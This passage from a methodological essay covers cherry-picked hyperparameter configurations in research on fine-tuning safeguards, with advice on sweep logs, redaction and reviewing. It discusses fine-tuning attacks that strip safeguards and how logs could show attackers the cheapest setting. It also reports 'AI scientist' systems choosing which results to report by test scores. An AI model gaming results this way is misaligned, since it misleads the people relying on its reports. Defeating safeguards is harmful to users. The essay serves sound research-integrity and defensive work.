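Researchers often object that nobody can count pilot runs, because a project may begin with weeks of half-working code and people forget what they tried. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed nine scientists about the data analysis behind one of their published papers. In 45% of the instances where the scientists described trying alternatives, they were looking for a better result, and in 30% their earlier plans hadn't worked. They left alternatives out because they preferred the desired result (about 29% of instances), doubted whether the omitted analysis was correct (31%), or faced social pressure or difficulty in explaining it (31%). Nine interviews can't show how common each reason is, but they show that omission often has innocent causes. Liu and colleagues also found that the scientists' analysis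 scripts often didn't preserve the full history.

A team can count its runs automatically by turning on its tracker when the project's code first trains a model and logging every run that produces a score somebody looks at. It can report runs that crashed before producing a score as a single total. An approximate number is still useful for work done before the tracker was on, and ACL Rolling Review likewise prefers an estimate of the computing budget to nothing. Dodge and colleagues concede that no count can capture past experience, which may have led a team to search only a narrow range. The team can at least say where its range came from.

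The effort is modest for a team that already uses a tracker. A row for each run takes up almost no space, and Keita and Homan compare the work of adopting their tool to that of adding a logging library. Preparing a log for release takes more care. The raw records for *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* contained account identifiers and network details that the researchers did not want to publish without review, which casts doubt on the claim in *Position* that logs, unlike code, raise hardly any privacy, licensing or security issues. During anonymous review, a username in a file path could also reveal who wrote the paper.

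Logs of attacks on safeguards carry a further risk, since a complete log shows which configuration removes a safeguard with the least effort. This helps an attacker more when successful configurations are rare. In the experiments by Rosati and colleagues, TAR and RepNoise failed at four of the five learning rates, so an attacker who guessed would probably succeed without the log. The log would help more if the attack depends on an unusual trick, such as the learning-rate schedule that Qi and colleagues designed to defeat TAR. Waiting for a fix before publishing doesn't help much with open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

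Harmful training data, model answers that contain usable instructions, and the weights of a successfully attacked model are often more dangerous to release than the learning rate, because they would save an attacker more work. Researchers can leave all three out of a sweep log, which needs only scores and settings.

If the settings are sensitive, a team can publish a redacted log. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* describes a complete private archive and a planned redacted public version, with a manifest that would link each public item to the hash of its private original. A safety team could use the same method to publish the scores, seeds and status of all its runs while replacing the settings of a few attacks with code names. Readers could still count the runs and see the worst case, and the team could later prove that it hadn't changed the hidden entries. A plain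 hash of a learning rate and step count would be easy to reverse, though, because an attacker could hash every likely combination and look for a match. The team should add a long random string to each entry before hashing it, and keep that string private.

Redaction can also remove the hyperparameter settings, which readers need most. For companies with trade secrets, Keita and Homan propose a minimal record that contains only final results, times, software versions and seeds. That would show how many runs a team made, but not whether the safeguard failed at one odd learning rate or at every rate above 1e-5. Publishing each learning rate rounded to the nearest power of ten would preserve most of that information and disclose less than the exact values.

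The team can also show the full log to reviewers only. Magnusson and colleagues recommend private submission for code that authors can't publish, and the NeurIPS checklist includes restricted access among the acceptable safeguards for releasing risky models. Reviewers could then check the selection rule against every run, but they rarely have much time, and later readers would have to trust them. The paper should therefore still report the number of runs, the range of results and the worst case.

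## How a reviewer can detect a cherry-picked configuration

From the paper, and sometimes the code, reviewers can establish that a result is fragile because it changes at a nearby configuration, or that the authors don't explain how they selected the reported one. They can rarely establish that the authors ran other configurations and hid them, because most reviewers never see a sweep log and the reported result would look the same either way. A review should therefore address the result, not the authors' motives.

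### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues measured how much a paper alone reveals about selective reporting, using projects by the two "AI scientist" systems that tend to choose what to report based on test results. In one experiment, they reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, then picked that candidate in 49% of trials, up from none before the reversal.

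The researchers then gave a language model 200 projects, half of which had this fault, and asked it to find them:

| Material | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 32% | 25% | 53.5% |
| Paper, logs and code | 67% | 27% | 70% |

Given only the paper, the model did little better than chance. Adding logs and code doubled the share of faulty projects it caught but did not reduce false alarms. If one paper in ten had this fault, only 12% of the model's flags would be correct when it saw the paper alone, compared with 22% when it saw all the material.

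The study tested one 2025 model and no human reviewers. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but it could do little about a paper that leaves out the relevant facts. The logs were also fairly complete because software wrote them, and most human projects lack such logs.

A stricter procedure can avoid most false alarms. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeat published experiments and audited the agents' results. One auditing agent had to point to the specific file or record that showed a violation, such as a copied number or a result chosen after the fact, and a second agent tried to refute the charge. Two people checked 818 of the results by hand and found 39 invalid. The better of two auditors caught 31 of these and wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid results. That auditor had full execution records, which reviewers seldom get, but reviewers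 can still cite specific evidence and look for an innocent explanation first.

### Seven warning signs

An unusual learning rate or step count with no reason given, such as 3.7e-5 for 430 steps, may be the setting that scored best in an undisclosed search. It may also come from an earlier paper, or from an automatic search that optimized only for task accuracy. A team can just as easily pick a familiar value, such as 2e-5, after seeing the results. The reviewer should ask where the value came from and which others the team tried.

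Settings sometimes change between tables, for example from a learning rate of 2e-5 in the main comparison to 1e-4 in a later one. The change can have a sound technical reason. Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a LoRA variant tends to be lower when the error surface curves more sharply at the start of training, as it does for PiSSA and two other variants. A smaller batch size may just mean that a larger model did not fit in memory. Whatever the reason, a reviewer can ask whether the main result holds at the other table's settings.

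If the best value in a sweep is the highest or lowest one tried, the true optimum may lie outside the range. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested eight learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3 and found that performance typically rises to a peak and then falls as the rate increases. A sweep that shows only the rise has stopped too early, though the researchers may have run out of computing time or seen training collapse at the next value. They can resolve the doubt by reporting the result at that value. A best value at the edge of the range means less for safety scores, because the lowest learning rate often gives the fewest harmful answers by changing the model least.

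If a configuration was run with only one seed, its good result may be due to luck. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) describes an experiment in which 16 identical training runs produced accuracies from 9% to 99%. The researchers who ran that experiment also surveyed 900 people, of whom 84% were unsure or unaware that such variation existed. Not knowing about the variation is therefore a likely reason for using a single seed, as is the cost of more runs. The reviewer can ask for the headline configuration and its closest rival to be rerun with new seeds.

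*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that a new method can look better than it is when baselines are left at their default settings. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, the variant LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA on school maths by 64% to 53% at a learning rate of 1e-6. The study attributes such gaps to plain LoRA's small early gradients, which leave it undertrained at low learning rates. Authors often use a baseline's published settings because they think that is fairest. The reviewer should ask how many configurations they tried for each method, and whether the strongest baseline improves when they tune it over the same range as the new method.

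Training may stop just before a trend changes. In the invented grid, the defended model's harmful-answer rate at a learning rate of 3e-5 is 8% after 100 steps, 15% after 300 and 52% after 1,000. If a plot ended at 300 steps, the safeguard would appear to be holding. The authors may have stopped there because their budget ran out or the task needed no more training. A run three times as long, with the learning-rate schedule stretched to match, would show whether the safeguard continues to hold.

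A paper's hyperparameters may also differ from those in its code, but such mismatches are so common that they are weak evidence of cherry-picking. When Wang and colleagues had AI agents compare 36 ICML 2026 papers with their code, the agents reported 41 contradictions over hyperparameters across 26 of the papers. One paper gave a learning rate of 1e-4, while its training scripts and 171 saved run files used 1e-3. A reviewer can't tell from a mismatch alone how much it affects the results.

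The correct settings are sometimes elsewhere in the repository. An agent that kept the released batch size and learning rate for a model called HELIX failed to reproduce the published results, but another version in the repository's history contained settings that reproduced them. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, list other harmless causes of mismatches between paper and code, such as later code updates, simplifications in the paper, and different people writing the paper and the code. They don't count a wrong default as a discrepancy if a user can select the paper's value.

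An automated check that finds no discrepancies is weak evidence that there are none, because the best models in one test caught only 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies. The reviewer should also ask which version of the code and which command produced the main reported result.

### Reviewing the invented grid

Suppose a paper reports only the headline configuration from the invented grid, a learning rate of 3e-5 for 300 steps. The safeguard cuts harmful answers from 55% to 15%, a gain of 40 points, and the authors conclude that it protects models during fine-tuning. The reviewer can't see the neighboring cells, which are:

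| Change from the headline configuration | Undefended / defended | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 1e-5 | 22% / 9% | 13 points |
| Learning rate 1e-4 | 80% / 74% | 6 points |
| 100 steps | 25% / 8% | 17 points |
| 1,000 steps | 75% / 52% | 23 points |

The four gains average about 15 points, which is 25 points below the headline gain. Random variation in the seed and test questions could explain several points of that gap but is unlikely to explain all of them. The gain is probably real at that configuration, but the conclusion is too broad.

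A safeguard should help most at intermediate settings, so an isolated peak is not suspicious in itself. The reviewer needs to find out how quickly the benefit falls on either side of the peak.

The most informative extra runs are those where a broadly effective safeguard and a narrowly effective one would give different results. A learning rate of 1e-5 for 100 steps is a poor choice, because both kinds would show a small gain. Three pairs of runs, each with one undefended and one defended model, would be much more useful:

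- 3e-5 for 1,000 steps, where the undefended model is sure to be harmful and a broadly effective safeguard should still show a large gain
- 1e-4 for 300 steps, which tests a higher learning rate in the same way
- the headline configuration with a new seed, which shows how much of the 40 points was luck

These pairs take 3,200 training steps in total, compared with 7,800 for the eight missing cells of the grid. If there is only enough compute for two pairs, the one with the new seed is the best to drop, because luck is unlikely to explain most of a 40-point gain. For a durability claim, it is enough to run the defended model and test whether it can still do useful work after the attack.

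The request to the authors could read:

> Your main result uses a learning rate of 3e-5 and 300 steps. Please explain how you chose these values and list any others you tried, including in pilot runs. If you already have results at higher learning rates or for longer training, a table of them would be enough. If not, please run both models at 3e-5 for 1,000 steps, at 1e-4 for 300 steps, and at the original settings with a new seed, and report task accuracy for each. If the gain is much smaller in these runs, I would still support publication with a claim limited to the settings where it holds. If you cannot finish the runs in time, please say in the abstract that the result comes from one configuration.

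In the request, the reviewer asks for existing results before new ones, makes no accusation, and commits in advance to how they will respond. A reviewer who keeps asking for configurations until one fails is also selecting results. That is legitimate if the paper claims durability, because a single failure refutes that claim, but unfair if it claims only an average improvement.

### Reading a real appendix

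A reviewer can apply these questions to *Beyond Average Safety*, by Taha Entesari and Mahyar Fazlyab (September 2026). Their method limits the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes the model's safe answer much less likely, and it corrects any training step that would break the limit. They first trained three models on safe answers, then fine-tuned each one separately on each of three tasks, which gives nine combinations of model and task. Each run used 1,000 examples of the task, and in the main comparison half of these were replaced with harmful material.

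Every defense was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 1e-5 for 20 epochs, or 2,000 steps. The paper explains that the long run exposes each defense to the harmful data for a long time, but it doesn't explain the learning rate or report any other. The rate matters more than usual because one of the method's settings is defined as 1 divided by it. With plain gradient steps, this setting brings the estimated violation back to zero at each step. But the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the steps, so a reader can't easily predict what would happen at another rate.

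The main results give averages and standard deviations over three fine-tuning seeds. The authors tuned the method's other three settings on one of the nine combinations in the main table and mention no separate harmful prompts for tuning, which would normally be a warning sign. But the configuration they adopted ranked only seventh of nine configurations for safety, with a harmful-answer rate of 32.0% in a range from 30.0% to 35.0%, and tied for the lowest task accuracy. Even the least safe configuration, at 35.0%, was slightly safer than the best rival method, at 36.3%. Favorable tuning of these settings therefore doesn't explain the method's lead on that combination.

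Making half the data harmful doesn't seem to have especially favored the method either. On the same combination, the method led the next-safest defense by about 2 points at that proportion and by 4 points when only 5% of the data was harmful.

Two tables appear to disagree. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths, the main table gives the new method an accuracy of 26.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points, while a later table gives 14.0% with no spread. The discrepancy may be innocent, because three runs at 14%, 33% and 33% would have the average and spread in the main table. The later table therefore probably shows one of the three seeds, which the authors could confirm in a sentence. If so, the model learned no maths in one run out of three, since it scored 17.0% before fine-tuning.

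The baselines raise the most important open question. These are the main table's results for the same model and task:

| Method | Harmful-answer rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No defense | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| New method | 36.0% | 26.7% |

At a learning rate of 1e-5, SafeLoRA and AsFT stay safe only by failing to learn the task, as Entesari and Fazlyab argue. They took rival methods' settings from the original papers where they could, but AsFT's main comparison used 5e-5. At that rate, AsFT might learn more maths, or it might become less safe.

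A reviewer could ask for this one comparison at 5e-5, with three seeds each for no defense, AsFT and the new method. SafeLoRA needs no separate training because it edits the undefended model afterwards. Based on the paper's step times for a simpler task, the training would take about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU. Maths examples may take longer, and testing the models would take additional time.

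The abstract also describes the method as consistently outperforming existing baselines, but the method had the lowest harmful-answer rate in only four of the nine combinations in the main table. Another defense, Antibody, appears only in an appendix, where it had a lower rate than the new method in eight of the nine combinations. The authors explain that the comparison is not clean because Antibody also changes the objective and length of the earlier safety training. That concern is reasonable, although two defenses in the main table also change both.

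The paper reports the unfavorable comparison with Antibody and notes that its own method was not retuned for it, and nothing here suggests a hidden run. A reviewer would still want to know how the learning rate was chosen and whether the competing methods do better at a different one. The code would help answer both questions, but the paper doesn't link to it.

### Why the p-curve transfers poorly

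Psychologists and economists have statistical tools for detecting selective reporting across a literature. The best known is the p-curve, the distribution of statistically significant p-values from many studies. If the effects are real, values near 0.001 should be more common than values near 0.05. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results became significant.

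A p-curve would miss most cherry-picked configurations because their results are usually real. Suppose the team with the invented grid tested each model on 400 harmful requests. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the headline gain of 40 points has a p-value far below 0.001, and the gain of 6 points at a learning rate of 1e-4 has a p-value of about 0.04. On a p-curve, the cherry-picked gain would therefore look like strong evidence, while the less flattering one would look suspect.

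Many safety papers report no p-values, and a single paper would contain too few to form a curve. Even with plenty of p-values, the curve need not rise toward 0.05 when researchers search across independent tests, according to *Detecting p-hacking* (2019), which develops more powerful tests for such cases. According to *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022), the chance of detection depends on how the researchers p-hacked, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

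Statistical tests for selective reporting can also fail in the fields where they are normally used. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) called the p-curve "structurally uninformative" for the studies it examined. A related test, which looks for results bunched around the significance threshold, had only three estimates at its standard width. Extra runs at neighboring configurations test a fine-tuning result much more directly.

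### Fairness to authors

Reviewers should ask questions freely, since authors can answer an unnecessary one in a paragraph. They should make accusations only with specific evidence, such as a log that contradicts a statement in the paper, because a false accusation can damage a career. Baumgärtner and Gurevych similarly say that automated checks should neither trigger rejection nor count as evidence of bad faith.

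Reviewers also have to avoid punishing openness. Nearly every criticism of *Beyond Average Safety* above depends on numbers that its authors chose to print. Without its appendices, the paper would have looked cleaner and reviewers would have had less to question. Authors will soon learn to disclose less if reviewers treat each unfavorable result as a reason for rejection. Reviewers should therefore count an unexplained gap more heavily against a paper than a disclosed weakness.

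Requests for more runs favor rich laboratories. Gundersen and colleagues note that a large computing budget already gives researchers an advantage, because they can tune a method more intensively. A few extra LoRA runs on a small model may take only an afternoon, but few university groups could repeat a search as large as TamperBench's. If reviewers demanded a search that large for every paper, they would mostly exclude the outside testers who have done much to expose weak safeguards.

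How many additional experiments a reviewer requests should depend on the paper's claim. A few new seeds are enough to check a claim that fine-tuning can harm safety, but a claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning requires a serious search for failures. A team that lacks the resources for that search can still publish a claim limited to the configurations it tested, as long as reviewers don't reject the paper for its narrow scope.
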